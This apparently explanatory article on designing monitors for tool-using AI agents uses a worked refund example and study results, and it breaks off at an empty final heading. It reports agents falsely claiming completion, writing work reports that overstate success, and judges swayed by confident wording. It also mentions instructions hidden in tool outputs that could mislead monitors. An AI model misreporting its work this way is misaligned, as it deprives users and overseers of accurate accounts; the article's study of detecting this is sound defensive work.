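# Designing monitors that track agent outcomes across multi-turn tool-use transcripts

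## What an agent transcript contains and what a monitor does with it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop with access to tools, which are functions that look up an order, edit a file, send a payment or do anything else the deployer has written code for. Companies use agents for work such as customer service, programming and security testing. Because agents can change records and move money, a mistake can do damage before anyone reads what the agent wrote, and many such mistakes produce no error message. This has led to interest in monitors. A monitor is a program or model, separate from the agent, that reads some part of a run and scores or flags it.

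### From tool call to transcript

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop in which its Claude models use tools. An application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools, with the input format for each. The model may answer with a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The application, not the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model then either requests another call or stops, usually because it has a final answer, although a length limit or a refusal can also end the loop.

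Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that each tool call has an ID, which its result repeats, so a reader can pair the two even when the model makes several calls at once. A step is one call and its result. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before the next, so it may contain a dozen steps or none. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, runs experiments with turns of this kind, in which the model acts on a user message until it replies without calling a tool, and then the next user message arrives. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, instead count every message as a turn, so a run of their "70 turns" might contain only a handful of user requests.

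The transcript, also called a trace or trajectory, is the ordered record of all this. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = (u, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ)), where u is the user's message, each a is a tool call and each o is the output of that call. In a multi-turn conversation, further user messages and the agent's replies come between these pairs.

The transcript does not include the environment, meaning the databases, files and services the tools act on. The outcome of a run is the state it leaves that environment in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the user the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, and the agent's closing sentence is weak evidence of that.

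### Why a run can fail without an error message

An error appears in a transcript only if some software raised one. In Anthropic's format, the application can attach an error flag to a result when the tool fails to execute, for example because a weather service is down. If the tool executes normally but returns last month's price, there is no failure for the application to flag. Agents also have trouble noticing this kind of plausible bad result, which has the expected format but the wrong content. Kraishan ran six models through 1,920 trials on 24 multi-turn tasks and inserted a single fault in most trials. Three of the fault types showed the agent an explicit error. The fourth let the call succeed but altered the returned value, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with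 an altered value. The second figure somewhat overstates how well they detected altered values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded.

A call can also be correctly formed but wrong for the task, typically because the user has changed the request. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, use the term intent drift for cases where superseded parts of a request still shape the agent's answer or action. They turned tasks with automatic graders into dialogues in which the user replaces or withdraws some requirements, and compared the results with those for the same final task given in one message. All eight models did worse on the dialogues. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 59.2% of tasks from the single message and 18.4% from the dialogues with the most revisions. Length alone does not explain the drop, since the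 mean score was 0.734 in a control with as many turns but no revisions, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for dialogues with revisions. Zhang and colleagues also note that by the time the user withdraws an item, the agent may already have derived plans or figures from it, which remain in the history and look consistent.

A service may also accept a call but carry it out later or not at all. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, asked agents to copy a file to a named storage site and confirm its arrival. In 23 of 56 runs with no injected fault, the file was not there by the 30-second deadline. Some models supplied the site's human-readable name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and its health signals showed no problem, but it did not copy the file. A refund can likewise fail after the call returns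 without an error. According to *The Refund object*, part of the payment company Stripe's technical reference, a refund's status can be pending, requires action, succeeded, failed or canceled. A bank may send a refund back, for instance because the customer has closed the account, and this can take up to 30 days, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*.

A run is a false success if the agent reports that the job is done when the environment state shows otherwise. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false successes in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They made up 45% of failed airline runs (roughly one in ten of all airline runs) and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani identified false successes by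 matching phrases in the agent's last message, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of the 200 failures that Advani checked by hand.

### A refund that fails in three ways

Several of these problems occur together in this short, made-up run. A customer has ordered a kettle and a toaster from a shop that charges a 10% restocking fee on returns.

1. The customer asks to return the kettle.
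2. The agent looks up the order. The result lists the kettle at $80 and the toaster at $45.
3. The agent reads the return policy. It sets the 10% fee and requires an eligibility check on an item before any refund for it.
4. The agent checks the kettle's eligibility. The result authorises a refund of $72.00.
5. The agent tells the customer that the kettle qualifies.
6. The customer says to return the toaster instead.
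7. The agent calls `issue_refund` for $72.00. The result is "queued".
8. The agent replies, "Your refund has gone through."

The run has two turns (lines 1 to 5 and lines 6 to 8) and four steps (lines 2, 3, 4 and 7). Every call executes, and no error appears.

The run still contains three failures. First, the agent based the refund on an outdated item and amount. It used $72.00, the price of the kettle less 10%, but the toaster's price of $45 less 10% is $40.50, so the customer would receive $31.50 too much. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of error, in which a figure comes from a request that the customer has since replaced. Second, the agent never checked whether the toaster was eligible, so even a refund of $40.50 would have been unauthorised. Third, the agent claimed completion in line 8 while the refund was still in the queue. The payment may well succeed later, but nothing in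 the run supported the claim when the agent made it.

The stale refund and the missing check are cross-turn failures. Each depends on how steps or turns relate to each other, so neither is visible in a single step or turn. Line 7, for example, is an ordinary refund call, and only lines 4 and 6 show that it is wrong. The premature claim also depends on a relation, but only between a result and the reply directly after it.

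### View, cadence and score

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by its view, cadence and scoring function. The view is the part of the transcript the monitor reads, and the cadence is when it must give a score. The scoring function turns the view into a number for how suspicious the run looks at that point. The researchers study misuse, meaning users who split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and attackers who plant instructions in tool results. Their definition doesn't depend on what counts as bad, so it applies equally well to other failures, such as a botched refund.

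In their experiments, the score runs from 1 to 10, and for most monitors it is the average of several samples from the same model. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor raises its first flag at the earliest scored message whose score reaches it. If no score does, the run passes. The monitor therefore flags a run exactly when the run's highest score reaches the threshold, which gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole run. That verdict omits the timing of the first flag, which matters because monitors in their benchmark often separated harmful runs from harmless ones well but still raised the first flag at the wrong moment.

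Monitors with the same view can score different things. Two of the monitors Pramod and colleagues tested both read the conversation up to the current message, but one rates the intent behind all the requests together and the other rates only the agent's current action. Cadence limits monitors more strictly, because a monitor can flag a problem only when it is run. In the refund run, a monitor that scores only the agent's replies to the customer would score at lines 5 and 8, and the refund request has already gone out by line 8.

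The main kinds of monitor differ in their view of the transcript. A local monitor reads only the latest reply, or the latest call and its result. At line 7 it would receive the name `issue_refund`, the amount $72.00 and the word "queued".

A history-reading monitor receives earlier steps, in full or shortened, each time it scores. Caldwell and colleagues, who study agents that perform penetration tests, start with a fixed policy and the proposed call, then add in turn the user's request, the earlier calls without their outputs, summaries of those outputs, and the entire transcript, including the agent's reasoning. The first two of these views contain no earlier steps. Each addition gives the monitor more information but also more text to process, which costs money. There is also a security risk, because tool outputs come from the environment, where an attacker may have written them, and an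 instruction hidden in one could mislead the monitor just as it could mislead the agent.

A state-recording monitor updates a compact record after each step and judges the next step against it. This monitor fits the same definition, because Pramod and colleagues allow a view to include the monitor's own earlier outputs. For the refund run, the record might hold the item the customer currently wants to return, the items that have passed an eligibility check, the sum authorised for each, and the status of any refund. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda for reliable agents, describes a comparable case in which a monitor blocks a refund because the agent has not yet verified the return receipt. It also mentions a running total of purchases, which a monitor needs to keep the agent within a budget across several calls.

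*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how monitors that can intervene work. The monitor keeps a state s, which records whatever the policy depends on. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor suspends it and works out the state that would follow. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor blocks the call, keeps the old state and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and the new state replaces the old one.

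### During the run or after it

To block a call, a monitor must score it before it executes. Caldwell and colleagues distinguish this pre-execution gating from post-hoc judging, which scores a finished transcript and so cannot prevent anything in that run. The gate receives the transcript so far and the proposed call. If it rejects the call, the agent must propose another or a human takes over. But the gate has to decide without seeing the call's result, which at line 7 means before the word "queued" appeared. A monitor may also score each step just after the result arrives. In the refund run, that is too late to stop the call but early enough to hold back the reply.

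Scoring afterwards suits evaluation, where nobody needs protecting and the evaluator can inspect the environment as well as the transcript. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund-support agent checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks the transcript for certain calls, including an identity check and a refund of no more than $100, and uses an LLM judge to assess the agent's manner with the customer. Evaluators can also test a live monitor offline by feeding it stored transcripts message by message, as Pramod and colleagues do. This takes few resources and is repeatable, but it cannot show how the agent would have reacted to a blocked call, because in the stored run the call went ahead.

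Three measures describe how well a monitor does. Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad.

Precision depends on how common bad runs are, and benchmarks contain far more of them than ordinary traffic does. On 1,000 benchmark runs, half of them bad, a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate raises 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 90%. On 1,000 deployed runs, 10 of them bad, the same monitor raises 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, for a precision of about 8%. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues cap the false-alarm rate at 10% and report the recall that a monitor reaches under the cap. Some monitors cannot meet the cap. If a quarter of good runs receive the highest possible score, for example, any threshold that flags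 anything has a false-alarm rate of at least 25%.

It also matters whether the measures refer to runs or to single steps. Caldwell and colleagues label 4,897 individual calls, 7.7% of which went outside the permitted scope. A false-alarm rate of 10% per call is much more disruptive than 10% per run. At 10% per call, a faultless run of 20 calls would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

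## Deciding which outcomes to track and where the truth comes from

A monitor's designer has to decide what counts as a failure, and which record to use to check for one, before deciding how much of the transcript the monitor should read. A monitor could track at least four outcomes of a run: the result of a single call, the final state of the environment, whether the agent followed the required procedure, and whether the agent's report is true.

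### Four outcomes that can disagree

In the refund run, the call in line 7 succeeded because the tool accepted the request. The other three outcomes were bad: the refund would be too large, the agent had skipped the toaster's eligibility check, and its report was premature.

Small changes to the run can make some of these outcomes wrong while others stay correct. If the agent skips the check but requests the correct $40.50, and the toaster happens to be eligible, the final state is correct and only the procedure is wrong. This is a silent fault, whereas a loud fault leaves the state wrong. If the agent does everything properly but the bank later sends the money back, the state is wrong even though the call and the procedure were correct. In that case, the agent's report was accurate if it said "I have requested your refund" but not if it said "your refund has gone through."

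Checking every call does not ensure that the task succeeds. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that control robot arms, adding an automatic check after each grasp and placement. The check agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases. Telling the agent about failed actions did not change the task success rate, which stayed at 73.3%. The share of failed runs that the agent declared complete fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Adding automatic retries lowered that share to 75.0%, but task success also dropped, to 66.7%. Each condition had only 60 runs, so the drop may be noise, but there is no sign that checking individual actions helped the agents finish more tasks.

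### Scoring a run from its final state

Most benchmarks for tool-using agents look mainly at the final state. In tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*, an LLM plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has a policy document and tools that read and change a database. Each task comes with a hidden list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, a program computes the score

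r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the listed changes produce. The second is 1 if the agent's replies contain certain required pieces of information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, will settle for whichever option saves more, and asks how much each would save. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64 somewhere in its replies.

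This method ignores the path, so the agent may look things up in any order and word its messages as it likes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that many different runs count as correct if they end in the target state. However, the method requires each task to have exactly one correct ending. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until they could find no ambiguity, and ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each retail task more than 40 times to find faulty tasks. Nobody does this for a real customer's request, so a monitor in deployment has no ready-made target database to compare against.

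AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated versions of nine apps such as Gmail, Venmo and Amazon, uses a looser test. According to *ProST* (2025), a program checks the final database against several handwritten assertions for each task. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), which compares benchmarks, notes that these assertions cover unintended changes as well as completion. Its comparison includes ToolSandbox, which also checks for milestones during the run and for events that must never happen. Assertions are easier to use in a deployed monitor than a complete target database, because whoever writes them needs to state only what must be true at the end and what must not have changed.

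Requiring the database to match a target exactly can also penalise good work. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a tau-bench run in which a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a ticket, but the airline's policy allowed neither for that ticket. The agent refused and offered a new booking for $186, which the policy did allow. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. It received full marks. If it had booked the flight as agreed, the database would have differed from the target and the agent would have scored zero.

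### Correct states reached the wrong way

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can score 1 and still break the rules, for instance if the agent issues a return without the explicit confirmation the policy requires. The tools enforce some rules, such as by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but leave others to the agent. The airline's booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, although the policy sets the free allowance by membership tier and cabin class. The benchmark supports extra checks on actions and messages, but most tasks leave them out of the main score, according to *A Matter of TASTE*.

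To find out how often this matters, Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. They then used GPT-5 as a judge, giving it each transcript along with the policy and the correct solution. The judge checked whether the agent acted according to the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported the tools' data accurately, respected the customer's stated preferences, and answered the customer's questions. The researchers call a run a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark's own check but fails at least one of these six.

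About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 78% of Mistral's successes on airline tasks. Excluding corrupt successes changes the ranking of the models. On retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi by 68% to 61% under the standard score, but Kimi beat Mistral by 27% to 16% when only clean successes counted.

These percentages are larger than the share of runs that broke a required procedure, because several of the six questions concern what the agent told the customer. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand. They counted 50 with an action or decision that did not comply with the policy, 58 with a false statement about the policy, and 37 with false data such as a wrong price (one run could have several errors). One Kimi run had errors of all three kinds, although its final database was correct. The agent gave a flight's departure time as 5 p.m. when the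 tool result showed 23:00. It also offered to put the refund on a certificate, which the policy did not allow, and when that payment failed, it switched to the customer's gift card without asking.

The manual reading confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of the judge's verdicts, depending on the model. It covered only runs the judge had flagged, so it shows that false alarms were rare but not how many corrupt successes the judge missed.

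### Completion claims that the state contradicts

In the reverse case, a false success, the agent reports completion but the state is wrong. Advani found that the rate of false successes in tau2-bench varies with who can change the database. In airline and retail, only the agent can, which researchers call single control. False successes made up 44–52% of failures in those domains according to the paper's introduction (45–48% in its results). In telecom, they made up 3%. Telecom has dual control, meaning that the simulated customer can call tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains. False claims may well be rarer there because customers can check for themselves. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only dual-control domain in the data and also differs from the others in other ways.

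AppWorld allows a cleaner test than matching phrases in a closing message, because its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. Advani took published runs by four older model families, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that stopped without writing a verdict. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the remaining 1,879 failed runs. This percentage covers only failed runs with an explicit verdict, from designs that could report failure, so it is not the share of all AppWorld runs that end in a false claim.

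Newer models still falsely claim to have completed tasks. In robot tasks run by Bai and colleagues, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9%. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again. When Bai and colleagues showed the last camera images to a new instance of a model, it recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, so the agents often already had the evidence they needed.

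Looking again does not always help, though. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines all 45 failures of the model Kimi K3 in one setup on Terminal-Bench 4, a collection of hard command-line tasks. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and in every report it said it had verified all the requirements. It had run checks, but against its own criteria. In one task, the agent had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. It compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the design's output, found no differences and reported a perfect match, but the benchmark's hidden test found 123 wrong pixels.

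If the agent's own report is unreliable, another LLM can read the transcript and judge the outcome. Advani tested five LLM judges with five different prompts on 295 tau2-bench runs, measuring AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. The best combination reached 0.64, compared with 0.5 for chance, and adding the full task specification did not improve on that.

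The judges paid too much attention to confident language. Three of them rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. Deleting the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the wording of that message cannot be the whole problem. On AppWorld there was no closing message, and the judges saw only the sequence of calls. They took long and complicated sequences as a sign of completion, even when the agent had only read data. The best AppWorld score was 0.54, from a prompt that warned the judge about read-only sequences.

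### Reports that go further than the work

An agent's report can be wrong even if the task succeeded, and in ways that a single "done" or "not done" label misses. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or it went beyond what those records established. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one such claim.

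In a separate set of 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. The rest were misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong thing, and faulty technical explanations. These shares may not hold for errors that nobody noticed.

In many of these cases the agent had done real work but drawn too broad a conclusion from it. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a branch other than the one the developer's pull request tracked. Another reported that production was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A third tested a plugin with a mock client and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user next tried it. A monitor that checked only for passing tests or a healthy service would have approved all three.

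Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, based on GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the record of the work behind it, picks out the claims that the record can confirm or refute, and checks each against the evidence. Its instructions include the types of error found in the first part of the study. For the baseline, the same model received the same material and a simple request to find unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The baseline found 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the baseline. The same team produced the labels and the detector, and notes that the two may share errors.

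This looks much better than the results of Advani's judges, but FaithDetector's task is also easier to do from a transcript. FaithDetector checks whether the record supports each claim, while Advani's judges had to determine whether the environment ended in the right state, which the transcript may not show. In the refund run, a monitor could establish from line 7 alone that "your refund has gone through" lacked support, but it could not determine from the transcript whether the money arrived.

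For evaluation, Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the task and the report separately. They also suggest a test with three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same task score but different report scores. Without the over-hedged report, an agent could do well by claiming almost nothing.

### When to read the state

Reading the environment directly avoids having to trust text, but the result depends on when the monitor reads it. The file-copying study by Orzechowski and colleagues measures this effect. Before each run, an operator set a 30-second deadline and a condition to meet, which for a copy was that the destination contain as many bytes as the original. A program outside the agent's session then read the state every three seconds until the deadline, and its readings determined whether the run had met the condition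 in time. The study compared this reference with four other ways of deciding whether the same runs had succeeded.

The first two columns of results below cover the 56 runs without an injected fault, of which 33 met the deadline and 23 did not. A false pass means the method accepted one of the 23, and a false alarm means it rejected, or could not decide on, one of the 33. The last column covers another 56 runs, in which the researchers delayed the transfer by 35 seconds. None of these could meet the deadline, so every acceptance was a false pass. The paper gives all its percentages out of 56, but for the first two columns, dividing by the number of runs in which the error was possible (23 for false passes, 33 for false alarms) is more informative.

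| How the method decides | False passes, no fault (of 23) | False alarms, no fault (of 33) | False passes, injected delay (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports completion | 21 | 9 | 37 |
| No alarm from calls or service health | 14 | 1 | 47 |
| LLM judge reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| One state read when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State reads until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because that method is the reference. The transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, made the opposite mistake from Advani's judges. It almost never accepted a bad run, but it failed to accept 20 of the 33 good ones, including four where the researchers could not parse its output. Such a judge seems unsuitable as the only check on whether a task was completed.

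A single read at report time did nearly as well as the reference here, and it takes far fewer resources than repeated reads. It did much worse on the study's second task, deleting a file from every site. A deletion was complete only when the file's path was gone and no site still held any of its data. Of the 16 deletions that missed the deadline, the single read accepted 9. The transcript judge accepted none of them, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. A single read shows the state at only one moment, so a read after the deadline, for example, can't show whether a change came in time. Two tasks are too few to establish in general when one read is enough.

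The agents had also read the state themselves, usually to little effect. Of the 21 false completion reports in the runs without a fault, 20 followed at least one such read. In six cases the agent saw nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. In five it treated the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and in four it checked the total size of the parent folder instead of the file. In another five the copy did arrive, but after the deadline. A check's usefulness therefore depends on which field it reads and when.

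The choice of deadline can greatly change how many runs fail. In 19 of the 56 runs without a fault, the copy never arrived. With a 10-second deadline, all 56 would have failed because the other 37 copies would have been late. With a 40-second deadline, only 20 would have failed. The condition also compares file sizes, not contents, so a corrupted file of the right size would pass.

### An outcome specification for the refund

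For the refund run, the designer can record these decisions as a list of fields, each with a required value, a source of truth and a time to check it.

| Field | Required value | Source of truth | Time of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and amount | Toaster, $40.50 | Customer's latest request; price in the order record; fee in the return policy | Before the refund call |
| Eligibility | Toaster approved for return | Result of an eligibility check on the toaster | Before the refund call |
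| Call result | Accepted, with a refund ID | Response from the refund tool | Right after the call |
| Agent's report | Claims no more than the refund's current status supports | Payment provider's record for that refund ID | Before the reply goes out |
| Refund status | Succeeded, for $40.50 | Payment provider's record for that refund ID | Repeatedly until the deadline |
| Other changes | None | Shop's database before and after the run | End of the run |

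In the original run, the first two fields fail before any money moves, because the call is for $72.00 and the only eligibility result is for the kettle. If nothing stops the call, its result passes because the tool accepts the request. The report fails because the refund was only "queued", not "gone through". In a corrected run, the report "I have requested a refund of $40.50, and it is being processed" would have passed.

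The monitor needs a way to record that a refund is still pending while the payment is in the queue. It also needs a verdict for cases where it cannot read the provider's record. Orzechowski and colleagues use "not determined" for this, and their system never counts a failed read as success. The shop also has to decide how long the monitor keeps checking. Because a bank can take up to 30 days to send a refund back, a monitor that stops after a week will give quicker verdicts but miss some late returns. In a test environment, the evaluator controls the queue and can make some refunds fail on purpose.

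A monitor can check the first three fields from the transcript alone, and in this run it could also catch the premature claim that way. It needs read access to the payment provider and the shop's database to check the last two, because the transcript stays the same if the refund fails a week later.

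## Checking only the latest output

A local monitor reads only the latest tool call and its result, or the latest reply. It does not have to store or reread the conversation, so it takes little computation and can react before the agent moves on. Tool results come in a fixed format, so a program can often check them with rules. Monitors that read replies are usually LLM judges, because replies are free text.

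### Learning what a normal result looks like

Telling agents to check results themselves may not be enough. When Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result, its detection of faults did not change. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) puts the check in a separate program instead. The program holds outcome contracts, which are rules that every result of a given tool should satisfy. It learns these rules from runs in which no tool failed. For each tool, it collects the calls and results, and keeps a rule only if there are enough examples and all of them satisfy it.

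The rules take a few simple forms. The examples in the last column are made up for the shop in the refund run.

| Kind of contract | When the program accepts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required field | The field appears in every result | Every order has a status |
| Type | The program records every type it has seen in the field | A price is a number |
| Echoed argument | The field equals the call's argument in all examples, of which there are at least 2 | The result shows the order ID that the agent asked for |
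| Positive number | The field is a number in at least 3 examples and always above zero | A price is above zero |
| Allowed categories | The field's name is on a list of typical category names, and at least 4 examples contain at most 8 different values | A refund is queued, succeeded or failed |
| Linear relation | At least 4 examples, with at least 3 different values, all fit g = αf + β for two fields f and g | Authorised refund = 0.9 × price |
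| Date order | For one of three fixed pairs of date fields, the first date is never later than the second in at least 2 examples | An order's date is not after its delivery date |

The minimum numbers guard against coincidence. For example, any two points lie on a straight line, so a linear relation that fits only two examples is no evidence of a real pattern.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor mainly on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in which some tools fail and other tools can do the same job. They split the tasks into five groups and checked each group using only contracts learned from the other four. The five resulting sets contained 15,041 contracts in total and took under two seconds to build, with no model calls.

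Contracts can also come from sources other than clean runs. For AppWorld, the researchers derived them from the published response formats. For the retail tasks of tau-bench, they used the shop's order database to derive rules such as "the net payment equals the total price of the items" for uncancelled orders.

### From a broken contract to a note

During a run, the monitor handles each result as follows:

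1. It compares the call and its result with the contracts for that tool.
2. If the result breaks none of them, the monitor passes it to the agent unchanged.
3. If the result breaks one, the monitor looks up other tools that could do the same job and keeps those available in the current task.
4. It attaches a note that names the broken contract and lists the original tool and its substitutes.

The agent still sees the result and can ignore the note. In one ToolMaze run, a weather tool returned the temperature as text instead of the whole number seen in clean runs. The note gave the field, the expected type and the type received, and listed that tool and one other weather tool.

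On the harder ToolMaze tasks, the contracts flagged 79.6% of injected silent faults and falsely flagged 1.39% of clean results. An earlier version that checked only the published formats flagged 55% of faults, with a false-alarm rate of 18%. These rates are per result, and false alarms add up over a run. In a separate test, 14 of 114 clean runs (12%) received at least one false note. Five of the 114 succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it, so the false notes may have done some harm, though variation between repeated runs could also explain these outcomes.

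The researchers also ran the monitor on recorded responses from 427 public tools, without injecting any faults. It flagged 0.80% of the responses. The researchers did not check every flag, and many may be harmless format changes, but some were real failures. For instance, a flight-tracking tool had returned an "invalid ident" error inside a response marked as successful.

### Whether the notes help agents recover

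Panthi and Abdelfattah measured the effect on agents by giving each of four models 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, once with notes and once without. The agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without notes and 90 (28.1%) with them, so most runs failed even with the notes. Agents in both conditions were instructed to consider whether results made sense, so a general reminder cannot explain the gain. A fifth model, tested separately, completed 5 of 80 tasks without notes and 20 with them.

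On tau-bench retail, the monitor's notes raised completion by 14.0 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 12.0 for V4 Pro. Each model faced two faults on the same 50 tasks, and most of the gain came from one of them. When the order status was a value the database never uses, Flash's completions rose from 6 to 20 of 50. When the payment did not match the item total, Flash's completions stayed at 35. V4 Pro gained six points on that fault, which could easily be chance. The agents often finished the task despite the second fault, so the notes had less room to help. In a later AppWorld test, the monitor attached notes in all 32 faulty runs, but the agent completed 25 tasks both with and without them.

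A note contains a warning and a list of tools, and the researchers ran a control to separate their effects. They gave both DeepSeek models 57 ToolMaze tasks and attached a general warning to every tool result, either with or without the list. The agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warnings, 30 with the warning alone, and 43 with the warning and the list, so removing the list removed nearly all of the gain. Most of the gain came from V4 Pro, which rose from 12 completions without warnings to 24 with both the warning and the list, while Flash rose only from 17 to 19.

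Another control kept the list but replaced the description of the broken contract with a general warning, and this made no detectable difference. The test could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more, so the description may still have a smaller benefit. Notes can also help without the list. On tau-bench, they gave only the broken rule and the expected and observed values, without naming particular tools, and still produced the large gain on status faults.

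The list works only if some other tool can do the job, and a shop with a single refund tool has no substitute. Higher completion is also weak evidence of good detection, because agents in the control improved when every result carried the same warning. The 79.6% and 1.39% figures are the relevant ones for an evaluator who wants to know which runs went wrong, and both depend heavily on the kind of fault.

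The researchers compared the notes with an LLM reviewer, adapted from an earlier design, that checked each call before it ran. On 160 runs, agents completed 29 unaided, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the notes. The reviewer raised model costs by 498%, compared with 7% for the notes. A better-tuned reviewer might have helped more, but it would still need extra model calls.

### Wrong results that break no contract

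Panthi and Abdelfattah designed the faults in tau-bench and AppWorld to break their contracts. For a harder test, they took faults from a published survey of failures in a production system. These faults were written with access to the survey but not to the list of contract types. Detection fell to 46.1% with V4 Flash and 45.3% with V4 Pro. With Flash, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that affected structured values, but only 6 of 27 that left plausible text. It missed all eight truncated results.

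The notes did not change the completion rate in this test, since agents without them already completed about two thirds of the runs. The researchers could trace 122 runs without notes, and in 27 of them the corrupted value appeared in a later call or in the final answer. Of those 27 runs, 17 still passed the benchmark.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested the same kind of contracts on a fault that leaves no trace in the result. Their agents asked a catalogue how many records met two or three conditions. The service ignored part of the request and returned a wrong count with no error. This also happens with real services. Of the 15 public research services the team probed, 11 silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake, and one returned a count 691 times too large.

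The contracts flagged 3.5% of runs with a wrong count and 6.2% of clean runs, so they didn't help detect wrong counts. Suppose a catalogue has 100 red items, 30 of which are large, and the service ignores any condition on size. It returns 100 for "red and large", which looks as normal as the correct count of 30. The team's own monitor sends extra queries to the same service, such as "red and not large", which also returns 100. The two counts should add up to the count for "red", but that is also 100, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

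Agents often used a faulty count even after the monitor found the error. Across seven open models, agents gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of faulty runs with no monitor and 70.1% when the monitor attached a warning. Telling them that they could also answer "cannot be determined" lowered this to 18.2% on average, though one model still got 59% wrong. When the monitor withheld the count, only 1.7% of answers were wrong, mostly because the agents gave no count at all. Warnings helped the agents in ToolMaze much more, perhaps because they had another tool to use.

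A tool can also work correctly but receive a faulty call. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a runtime monitor that includes a rule to stop a run at the second error from a tool or from the check on a call's format. Gurram intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rule fired about as often with the change (3.2% of 374 runs) as without it (3.5% of the same tasks).

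The tool had correctly reported the weather in Manchester, so there was no error to count. The executed call would also pass an echo contract, because both the call and its result name Manchester. Gurram suggests comparing arguments with the user's request, which would target the mistake directly. But a monitor that reads only the latest call can't make this comparison if the request came many turns earlier. The error rule also can't detect an agent that invents a result without calling a tool, because there is no tool result to check.

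### Why identical views get identical verdicts

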